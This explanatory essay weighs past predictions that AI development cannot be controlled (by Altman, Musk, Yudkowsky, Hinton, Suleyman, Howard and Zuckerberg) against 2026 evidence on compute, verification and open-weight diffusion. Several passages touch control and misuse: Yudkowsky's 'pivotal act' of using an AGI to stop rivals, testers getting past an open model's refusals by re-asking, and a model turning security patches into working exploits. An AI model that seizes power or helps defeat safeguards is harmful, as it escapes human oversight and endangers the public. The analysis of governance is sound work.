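# How past predictions that AI development cannot be controlled have held up

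## What would controlling AI development mean, and how can an old prediction be checked?

Controlling AI development means that people, acting through governments, companies or agreements between them, can find out who is building the most capable AI systems, slow that work down, and agree on limits that the builders then follow. Controlling an AI system, by contrast, means that a finished system does what its operators want and stops when they tell it to. People mix the two in public debate because many of those who want to slow development fear that operators will lose control of future systems.

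Since about 2015, company heads, researchers, investors and officials have predicted that attempts to control AI development would fail, while others have predicted that particular measures would work. Many of these predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened. A fair comparison requires defining terms and then setting rules, because "AI can't be controlled" has several meanings, a few of which no evidence could prove or disprove.

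### What it takes to build a leading model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that it can write, code, translate and answer questions instead of doing one job. Definitions differ on the exact cutoff. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including one that dismisses the phrase as hype. Under any definition based on capability, the frontier moves as models improve. The leading model of early 2023 is far behind it in December 2026. A forecast that "everyone will have frontier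 models" may therefore come true for the models that were at the frontier when it was made, but stay false for the newest models each year.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Compute is the computing power used in training, and people measure it in chips or in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a frontier run costs about $500 million.

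Most proposals for controlling AI development start from compute, which AI needs along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. A big cluster of chips draws a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply them, anyone with access can count them, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making them. Lawmakers have therefore set compute thresholds, which are numbers of training operations above which a legal duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known, 10^26 in US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act.

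Compute is an imperfect means of controlling AI development, though, partly because better algorithms can reach the same capability with less of it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Over two years that is a factor of 4 to 36, so a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take between 2.5 × 10^25 and about 3 × 10^24. At the fast end it drops below the European threshold as well as the American one. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, already used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for any international agreement that depends on checking compute. A commenter replied that "most" means the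 very largest models could have used more.

Control can also be lost when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the model, so control over it ends on the day of release, but it may still be possible to control who trains the next one.

### Seeing, slowing and agreeing

People who say that AI development is beyond control usually deny one of three abilities, and each has its own policy tools.

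Seeing means that outsiders know who is training what. The oldest tool for this is a duty to report large training runs. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules serve a similar purpose by requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their customers and report some of them. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for rented clusters at 10^20 operations per second, plus a minimum network speed. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The weakness of these rules is that they depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing thresholds all rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

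A more intrusive tool is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The public may still not see what these evaluators see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR got a close look at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Whether outsiders could see the evidence therefore depends on whether "outsiders" means the evaluators or the public.

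Slowing AI development means making capabilities grow less quickly than they otherwise would. A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above some level. Pacing slows the growth without stopping it, and by late 2026 there were fairly specific proposals for doing so. Kaplan describes one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which companies would adopt common limits on measured capability and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move compute away from capabilities research and publish the split. In their example, that research falls from 66% to 20% of compute. A safety framework, a company's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, can also slow development if the safeguards are not ready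 in time.

Export controls, which require a government licence to sell advanced chips or chip-making tools abroad, also slow development, but only in the countries they target. They can work as designed while the world's frontier moves as fast as ever. Someone who says "you can't slow AI down" may mean one country or the whole world, and the prediction may well have held up differently in each case.

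Agreeing means that rivals accept common limits and keep them. Companies usually do this through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. States use treaties or looser agreements, and the hard part is knowing whether the other side is cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides this problem into locating chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are authentic. Inspectors with access to data centres might be able to start counting chips immediately, but most of the other methods would need years of research first.

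The tools overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which access to the newest chips could depend on accepting oversight, so a tool for slowing development would also be a reason to agree to oversight. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls also make verification easier, because fewer governments then have to take part.

### "Cannot", "will not" and "would backfire"

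Predictions against control also differ in kind. A "cannot" claim is that control is impossible, a "will not" claim is that it won't happen, and a "would backfire" claim is that trying would do harm. These arguments are much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1991 that opponents of reform keep using the same few objections. *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces his definitions of them: futility (the reform won't make a noticeable difference), perversity (it will worsen what it was meant to fix) and jeopardy (it will endanger an earlier gain). Futility is close to "cannot", and the other two are versions of "would backfire". According to the New York Review of Books, Hirschman found these objections to be mechanical and often wrong. This is a good reason to check them, but not to presume them false.

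The kinds need different evidence. Take a pause in training, such as the one that an open letter asked for in March 2023:

| Claim | No pause comes, and nobody with power seriously tries | The leading developers try in earnest and fail | A pause happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There will be no pause" | Borne out | Borne out | Refuted |
| "A pause is impossible" | Not tested, with a little support | Strong support | Refuted |
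| "A pause would backfire" | Not tested | Not tested, unless the attempt itself did harm | Depends on what followed, compared with what would have happened anyway |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher Estlund (2011) proposes that people are able to do whatever they would usually manage if they tried and kept trying. On that definition, people not doing something is very weak evidence that they can't. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, quotes Estlund's example that dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, though you will almost certainly never do it. Carey also shows that "feasible" in political argument can mean possible, likely, or likely to succeed if tried, so a speaker can shift from "won't" to "can't" without anyone noticing.

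A failure to pause AI development is stronger evidence that a pause is impossible the harder people tried to achieve one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a pause is impossible. The observer also thinks that, if a pause is possible, it had only a 10% chance of happening by the date in question, because few powerful people wanted one. No pause happens. This outcome was certain if a pause was impossible and 90% likely if it was possible, so the observer's confidence in impossibility should rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Now suppose instead that the leading companies tried hard to pause and failed, and that they would have had an 80% chance of success if a pause was possible. The observer's confidence should then rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

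Competition complicates this, because each company may be able to stop but unwilling to unless the others do. Estlund notes that the right threats and incentives often get people to do what they seemed unable to bring themselves to do, and laws and treaties exist partly to provide those threats and incentives. So the claim that rivals cannot coordinate often means only that they cannot do so under present incentives, and a new law could change those incentives.

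### Rules for checking

A prediction can be checked if it has a named speaker, a date and the speaker's own words. The next step is to identify an event or state of affairs that would show the claim right or wrong. Each prediction then gets one of four verdicts, based on evidence up to 6 December 2026: borne out, partly borne out, refuted or not tested.

Suppose an investor said in 2023 that governments would never know who was training powerful models. A reasonable test is whether, by the cut-off, any government was receiving legally required reports on large training runs. If none was, the claim is borne out. If the reports covered the leading developers and officials could check them, it is refuted. If the reports left out important developers or officials could not check them, it is partly borne out. If the investor had instead said "could never know", and no government had ever asked,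 the right verdict would be "not tested".

The claims to check were made between 2015 and 2024 by people who were influential at the time: heads of AI companies, researchers, investors and officials. They concern control over AI development, not how clever AI would become. Predictions that control would work go through the same tests, for two reasons. First, collecting only one side's failed predictions would make everyone on that side look foolish or naive. Second, the same limits on evidence apply to both kinds of prediction. For example, Scher and Thiergart judged that verifying many international agreements on AI was likely feasible, given substantial political will. The absence of a verified treaty would neither refute that judgment nor prove a treaty impossible.

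Vague wording is the most common problem in checking an old prediction. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* points out that researchers can score a forecast only if it describes the event clearly enough to tell whether it happened, and most real forecasts don't. Words for likelihood are just as vague. In a poll by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, which *vague verbiage in forecasting* reproduces, people took "a fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%. When a forecaster says only that something will probably happen, whether it happens is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgement. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* recalls a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a New York Times journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market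 had given that outcome a 25% chance.

A prediction may also lack a deadline. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained in a 2015 master class for Edge that prominent pundits make dramatic statements without "specifying the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood", so nobody can assess their accuracy. Sometimes the context supplies a date, as when the prediction concerns a bill then before a legislature. Otherwise, a prediction that something will happen stays untested until it happens, and a prediction that something will never happen can be shown to hold only up to the cut-off date.

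Hindsight bias is the hardest problem to avoid, because anyone searching in 2026 knows how things turned out. The quotations that come up first are those that aged very badly or very well, and a checker may choose whichever test gives the neater verdict. It helps to base the test on the speaker's words and the situation at the time, and to include dull claims that came out as expected. Even then, the collection is not a random sample of ten years of speeches, interviews and testimony, so the share of claims that held up cannot measure how good the forecasters were.

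## Who said AI development could not be controlled, and on what grounds?

Between 2015 and 2023, five prominent people made general claims that AI development could not be controlled: the AI company founders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton. Their reasons overlapped a good deal, but they did not all claim that the same thing was impossible.

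### Altman's email and the founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

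Altman's claim that AI cannot be stopped is narrow. He did not discuss whether governments could monitor AI or slow it down, and in the same email he promised to "aggressively support all regulation", which suggests he did not think every kind of control was hopeless. He gave no reasons for his claim. His case for starting another laboratory is also incomplete, because even if nobody can stop AI, a new laboratory is a good idea only if it doesn't make the race faster or more dangerous.

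The rivalry with Google mattered to both men. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk in 2016 on DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI (2015) had already announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It planned to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

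MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On the company's page today, the sentence ends at "as possible". Under either wording, a man who thought AI unstoppable had helped to found an organisation that would spread the knowledge needed to build it, which raises the question of whether such claims are self-fulfilling. The founders knew that openness was a choice. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk by email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

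### Musk, Yudkowsky, Hinton and Suleyman

Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast on 7 September 2018 that he worried less about AI than he used to, mostly because he had become more fatalistic (transcript in the Singju Post). He had tried to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it: "This was futile. I tried for years." He mainly blamed the slowness of government. He said that after a new technology causes deaths, it takes many years to go through an outcry, an investigation and a committee before there are any rules. Carmakers, he said, had fought off seat-belt rules for more than a decade. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous."

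Musk claimed that people will not control AI development, rather than that they cannot, and he left some room for doubt. When Rogan asked whether people were now more inclined to listen, Musk said that maybe they would. His better-known line from the interview, "we will not control it", is about controlling a self-improving AI system, not its development. Musk said he had taken his warning to President Obama, Congress and the state governors, but one man's failed lobbying is weak evidence. His seat-belt argument is better because it makes a testable assumption, that lawmakers act only after people have died. The American order and the European act that set the compute thresholds both came before any disaster of the kind Musk had in mind, although passing a rule early doesn't necessarily slow anyone down.

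Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, gave the most detailed reasons. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists the ways he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at nearly all mental work, to kill everyone. Most of the list is about making AGI safe, but point 4 is about not building it. It begins, "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI' because GPUs are everywhere". GPUs are the chips developers use to train AI.

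Yudkowsky argues that building AGI takes a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute, because chips are widespread and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Weaker and weaker groups therefore become able to build it, and he expected five more groups to be able to within two years of the first. If all the powerful groups hold back together, they only delay the day when a weak one succeeds. He concludes that whoever builds a safe AGI first must use it to stop everyone else, which he calls a "pivotal act". His example is burning all the GPUs in the world, though he says he doesn't recommend it.

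Yudkowsky qualifies the apparently absolute "cannot" in point 4 twice. In his preamble he says that nothing in the list is a claim about what is impossible in principle, only about what people are not on course to do in time. In point 4 he allows that restraint would work if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. That condition is extremely demanding, but it describes a policy. Less than a year later he publicly asked governments to restrict and track GPUs.

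The best reply came within two weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of the pessimism. He agreed that "don't build powerful AI" looked like a difficult policy problem, since it would need a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He had once thought there was a 50-50 chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge, but the response to COVID had made him less confident.

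Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's certainty. He thought governments might limit access to powerful computers through ordinary politics, which would be an unusual success by historical standards but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was overall. He argued that someone would need "extreme confidence about details of the policy situation" to prefer that an AI company seize overwhelming power, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about government to have it. Christiano admits that his own disagreements are "mostly stated without argument", so the exchange doesn't show that restricting computers would work. It does show that someone who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears could look at the same politics and see a difficult problem rather than an impossible one.

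Hinton's remarks are harder to establish because several versions circulated at once. His work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, and at the start of May 2023 he announced that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) repeats his remark to the New York Times that he could hardly see a way to keep "bad actors" from putting AI to bad uses. That remark is about the misuse of AI, not its development. In the same interview he said that the race between technology companies would become global without some kind of global regulation, which might be impossible. He said that you can find out who is working on nuclear weapons, but companies and countries could work on AI in secret. The newspaper paraphrased this last point rather than quoting him.

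Two days later he spoke at a conference run by MIT Technology Review. According to TechTarget, he did not think a pause in AI development was possible. MIT Sloan reported that month that he said stopping might be rational, but that the idea was naive and unlikely to happen, partly because companies and countries compete. It isn't clear whether he meant "not possible" or "unlikely", but his explanation, competition, fits "unlikely" better.

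Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, responded that week. He told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. In the same Fortune (2023) report, he attributed the difference to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist. That may be true, but it doesn't address Hinton's point about secrecy.

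Suleyman made the broadest claim of the five. He had co-founded DeepMind and Inflection AI before he published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. The book covers synthetic biology as well as AI, and defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Its first chapter, "Containment is not possible", ends by saying that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" and yet, for everyone's sake, "must be possible". The "must" expresses a need and is not evidence that containment can happen. But the book goes on to propose ten steps towards containment, and in an article that month, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) complained that nobody yet had a plan for regulating AI. His claim is therefore best read as saying that containment is not possible as things stand.

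Mustafa Suleyman bases his argument in *The Coming Wave* on history. He writes that almost every foundational technology has followed a "seemingly immutable law" by getting cheaper and easier to use, and spreading. Geopolitical rivalry, money and an open research culture now push AI the same way. His examples are skewed, however, because a technology that societies restricted early would probably never have become foundational, so a list of foundational technologies will contain few cases of successful restraint. The reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* read the book as an argument for containment by someone willing to fight for it, while Air University's reviewer thought it overstated the threat and offered remedies that Suleyman himself doubted.

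### The argument they share

None of the five sets out a complete argument, but their reasons fit together into one with four premises:

1. Rivals will not stop, whatever the others do.
2. Knowledge and hardware spread, so the number of capable rivals grows.
3. Nobody can detect cheating by a rival who has promised to stop.
4. Whoever slows down is overtaken.

If all four are true, no developer has a good reason to hold back, and any agreement to do so will fall apart.

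Altman, Hinton and Suleyman all rely on the first premise. It is easier to defend than it looks, because it requires only one capable rival to carry on. One company holding back alone doesn't refute it, and neither does delaying a product that isn't ready. The premise would be weakened if several capable rivals gave up something valuable together and stuck to it. Suleyman's version is weaker than it sounds, because he finds it hard to see how states or companies could be persuaded to give up these technologies "unilaterally", while most proposals for a pause ask them to do it jointly.

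Yudkowsky and Suleyman supply the second premise, which comes in two versions. In Yudkowsky's, a fixed level of capability is dangerous, and many groups will eventually reach it. A long gap between leaders and followers does not refute this, because it only delays the spread. Evidence that the spread can stop would count against it, for example because chip-making stays in a few hands and governments restrict sales. The other version says that many groups will be able to compete with the leaders at the frontier. Evidence against it would be that the number of such groups stayed small or the gap grew.

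Some evidence against the frontier version of the claim already existed in 2017. Sutskever told Musk in an email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, that the smallest computing cluster needed to be competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI says it realised that year that it would need billions of dollars. When the cost of entry rises this quickly, a field may end up with fewer serious competitors, even as older methods become available to everyone.

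Only Hinton states the third premise outright. One well-documented case would weaken it, whether outsiders found a large training run that its developer had tried to hide or inspectors confirmed how a rival was using its chips without taking the rival's word for it. The absence of known cheating would prove nothing, because cheating could have gone undetected. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons also sets too high a standard. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, yet the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons survived. An agreement on AI would need only a good enough chance of catching cheats before they gained much. Counting chips, which Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors might begin at once, could help.

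The fourth premise underlies Altman's wish to get there before Google and Yudkowsky's warning that, if a careful developer builds only weak systems, a careless one will soon build something deadly. One test is whether a leader that deliberately slowed down kept its place. The result would be hard to interpret, because companies probably find it easiest to slow down when they have a lead to spare, and a leader that stayed ahead might simply have had a large enough lead. Rivals slowing down in response would be clearer evidence, because it would show that the premise is wrong about what holding back leads to.

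If "almost definitely" means 95%, the claim rests on this argument alone and the four premises are independent of each other, the speaker needs to be nearly 99% sure of each premise, since 0.987 to the fourth power is about 0.95. Someone who is 80% sure of each should put the chance that all four hold at about 41%.

The four premises all depend heavily on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs an enormous data centre, few groups can build one, the electricity use is hard to hide, an agreement needs only a few signatures, and a leader that pauses has longer before weaker groups catch up. If a modest cluster is enough, all four premises become stronger. The most important forecast is therefore how much compute a dangerous model will need, and people who disagree about whether control is possible may often be disagreeing about that.

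Even if all four premises are true today, a government that can fine or shut down companies that refuse to slow down could make the first and fourth false. Rivalry between governments would be harder to address, because no authority has that power over them.

### Who stood to gain

Altman opened with the claim when he pitched a wealthy man on a laboratory that Altman would help run. It made building AI look like the responsible thing to do. Musk helped fund that laboratory, OpenAI. OpenAI, writing as his opponent in court, says he left its board in February 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. On Rogan's podcast, he followed his fatalism about AI with "If you can't beat it, join it" and presented this as the purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company. Suleyman was selling AI as well as a book. He says he is biased about whether the subject matters, but does not say the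 same about whether containment is possible.

Hinton and Yudkowsky had less to gain. Hinton had just given up a job at Google, although he too had taken comfort in the belief that AI was coming anyway, using what he called "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build AGI. If restraint was hopeless, his own field of AI safety became more important, but he had little to gain from that because he expected everyone to die.

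A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim against independent evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. Whether rivals would have stopped in 2015 doesn't depend on who benefited from saying they wouldn't. It also helps to see whether people with opposite interests agree, and here they partly do. Hinton and Yudkowsky would have liked to be wrong, but they still expected the race to go on. The founders were unusually well placed to judge the first premise, because when Altman, Musk and Suleyman predicted that somebody would go on building AI whatever happened, they were partly describing their own plans.

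## Did the ability to build advanced AI spread beyond reach?

The record to December 2026 supports about half of the claim that knowledge and hardware spread too fast for any rule to control. Models that run on laptops now have abilities that only one company's models had in early 2023, but the best models still come from a few very rich companies. This claim is easier to check than the other three premises because several groups have counted the developers of advanced models and measured how far the others trail the leaders.

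### Five versions of the claim

Yudkowsky made the most precise version of this prediction in June 2022. He expected that within two years of one group gaining the ability to destroy the world with AI, five others would have it too.

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo about the company's competitive position (Fortune, 2023). It leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that competitors can't overcome. Sernau's evidence was that hobbyists had begun refining LLaMA, a Meta model, after it leaked in March 2023. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps a model's very large grids of parameters fixed during training and trains two much thinner grids, whose product is then added to the original. According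 to Sernau, this shrinks the update by a factor of up to several thousand, so a refinement costs about $100. He concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that its control over how people use language models "is a fiction", and that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless OpenAI changed its stance. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed.

A month later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses and papers, and that only a government oppressive enough to police every computer could stop it spreading. He also wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people", so his fatalism was about the technology's spread, not the behavior of finished systems.

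On 10 July 2023, Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, made the strongest claim that AI development cannot be controlled, in response to a proposal to license the developers of frontier models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, called the spread of models "impossible to control", because people can easily steal and copy the files. He called limits on training compute "impossible to enforce", because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, as they had for the science project Folding@home. He also warned that licensing would hand enormous power to the few companies with full access to the best models. That warning conflicts with his claim about compute, because a licence would not give anyone a monopoly if volunteers could train a leading model at home.

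On 23 July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an open letter alongside the company's new open-weight Llama model. He expected Llama models to be "the most advanced in the industry" from the following year. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a thief could carry one on a thumb drive.

### How many developers caught up with GPT-4

Nobody has a model that can destroy the world, so testing Yudkowsky's forecast requires a substitute. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a good one because it was clearly ahead of every other model when it came out on 14 March 2023, and the two years he allowed ended in March 2025.

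According to Willison's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (2024), no other laboratory had produced a better model than OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of 2023. Google was the first to do so, in February 2024. By 31 December 2024, Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. Excluding OpenAI, that leaves 17 organisations 21 months after GPT-4's release, more than three times Yudkowsky's five.

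The count has weaknesses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, so the ranking partly reflects how pleasant a model's style is. Some entrants also hadn't built a model from scratch. Princeton University got on the list by refining Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a capabilities index, on which Gemma 2 9B scores about 120 and GPT-4 scores 126. But even if half of the 17 don't belong on the list, the count is still above five.

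By June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers had publicly announced over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 was the first to pass. One company may have several of these models, and the count leaves out developers who matched GPT-4 with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, yet V3 scores 133 to GPT-4's 126. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of nearly three a year, and possibly faster.

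Developers caught up faster with a newer model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150 on Epoch's index. Less than nine months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba all had models that scored at least as high. The margins of error are several points, so the two Chinese models may be slightly weaker than GPT-5. Still, about five other developers matched it in well under half the time that Yudkowsky allowed.

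His forecast has not been tested as he worded it. Applied to the leading models of 2023 and 2025, it held up but was too cautious. He also expected weaker and weaker groups to catch up. That prediction has held up less well, because nearly all the groups that caught up were well-funded companies.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Sernau's and Zuckerberg's predictions were specifically about open-weight models. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed models, whose parameters developers keep private.

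In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by three months on average. To measure the gap, Epoch takes the best open-weight model on each day, finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. Its next estimate, for early 2026, was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one. Epoch warns that even this may be too low, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder for public tests and companies sometimes keep their best closed models to themselves. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, supports the point about tuning, since it found that the gap was about twice as long on tests with private questions. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

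The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises and simulated attacks on company networks, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, ran its own tests and judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The most recent figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and covers only hacking ability.

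| Measured by | Ability and period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, 17 tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI | General, June 2026 | About 6 months |
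| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ too much to show a trend. AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was narrowing, while Epoch's average gap widened slightly. Both found that open-weight models lag by several months. Tunguz (2026), an investor, wrote in July that open-weight models had never taken a clear lead.

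Sernau's memo has been partly borne out. His technical advice has aged badly. He thought giant models were slowing Google down and recommended working on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 140 times that limit. Cheap refinement needs a strong model to start from, and someone has to pay for that model. He also doubted that people would pay for restricted models when free ones were comparable. When Patel's firm returned to the question in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, though they thought the latest open-weight models could do many of the same coding tasks. The prediction that open models will "eventually" eclipse OpenAI has no deadline, so it remains untested.

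The claim that control is a fiction has held up much better. When AISI tested recent open-weight models for hacking, it found that safeguards barely got in the way. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers just asked again. In October 2026, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. A company can still restrict what people do with its newest model, but it can't stop them from doing the same thing with someone else's model half a year later.

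Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama was wrong. At the end of 2025, closed models from OpenAI and Google had the top scores on Epoch's index. Nolan (2025) reported that July, in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, that Zuckerberg had already begun to change course. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scores close to the leaders and which Epoch lists as available only through Meta's own service. The lag figures can't settle Zuckerberg's separate argument about theft, because they don't distinguish a stolen model from one that its developer built.

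Meta's change of course shows that open-weight models near the frontier depend on a few companies paying to train them and then choosing to give them away. Governments could regulate that choice at home, but their rules would not bind developers in other countries, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The American government has mostly left the choice alone so far. As of August 2026, its voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

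### What it costs to stay in front

In 2023, Howard estimated that joining the leaders would cost about $100 million. He thought any big company could afford this, since even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest had $7 billion in annual revenue. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for one frontier training run now costs about $500 million. Such a company could still just about afford that, but keeping pace year after year costs far more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing cost $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone. That quarter's bill exceeds the annual revenue of Howard's smallest company.

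These bills include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so they overstate what a newcomer needs to spend on a single good model. Even so, few developers have the most capable models. In spring 2026, four American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had models that scored above 155 on Epoch's index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152.

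Could volunteers get around all this, as Howard suggested? A rough calculation helps. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card when he wrote, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. Suppose that 100,000 people each lend one, and that slow home connections cut the useful speed to a tenth, which is probably generous. Together they would manage 8 × 10^17 useful operations a second:

- DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would take about seven weeks.
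- GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, would take about ten months.
- Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, would take about 20 years, on Epoch's speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26.

It is somewhat plausible that developers outside companies could build a model a few generations old, and better algorithms keep making it more so. They have no realistic chance of keeping up with the frontier, though. The leading models on Epoch's index all came from companies.

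Howard's claim that compute limits are impossible to enforce has not been tested, because the American and European thresholds triggered requirements such as reporting but did not cap training. His claim that the spread of models is impossible to control has partly held up. Nobody can take back a model once its parameters are public, but no government has seriously tried to stop the leading developers from publishing them.

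### Old capabilities spread while the newest stay with a few

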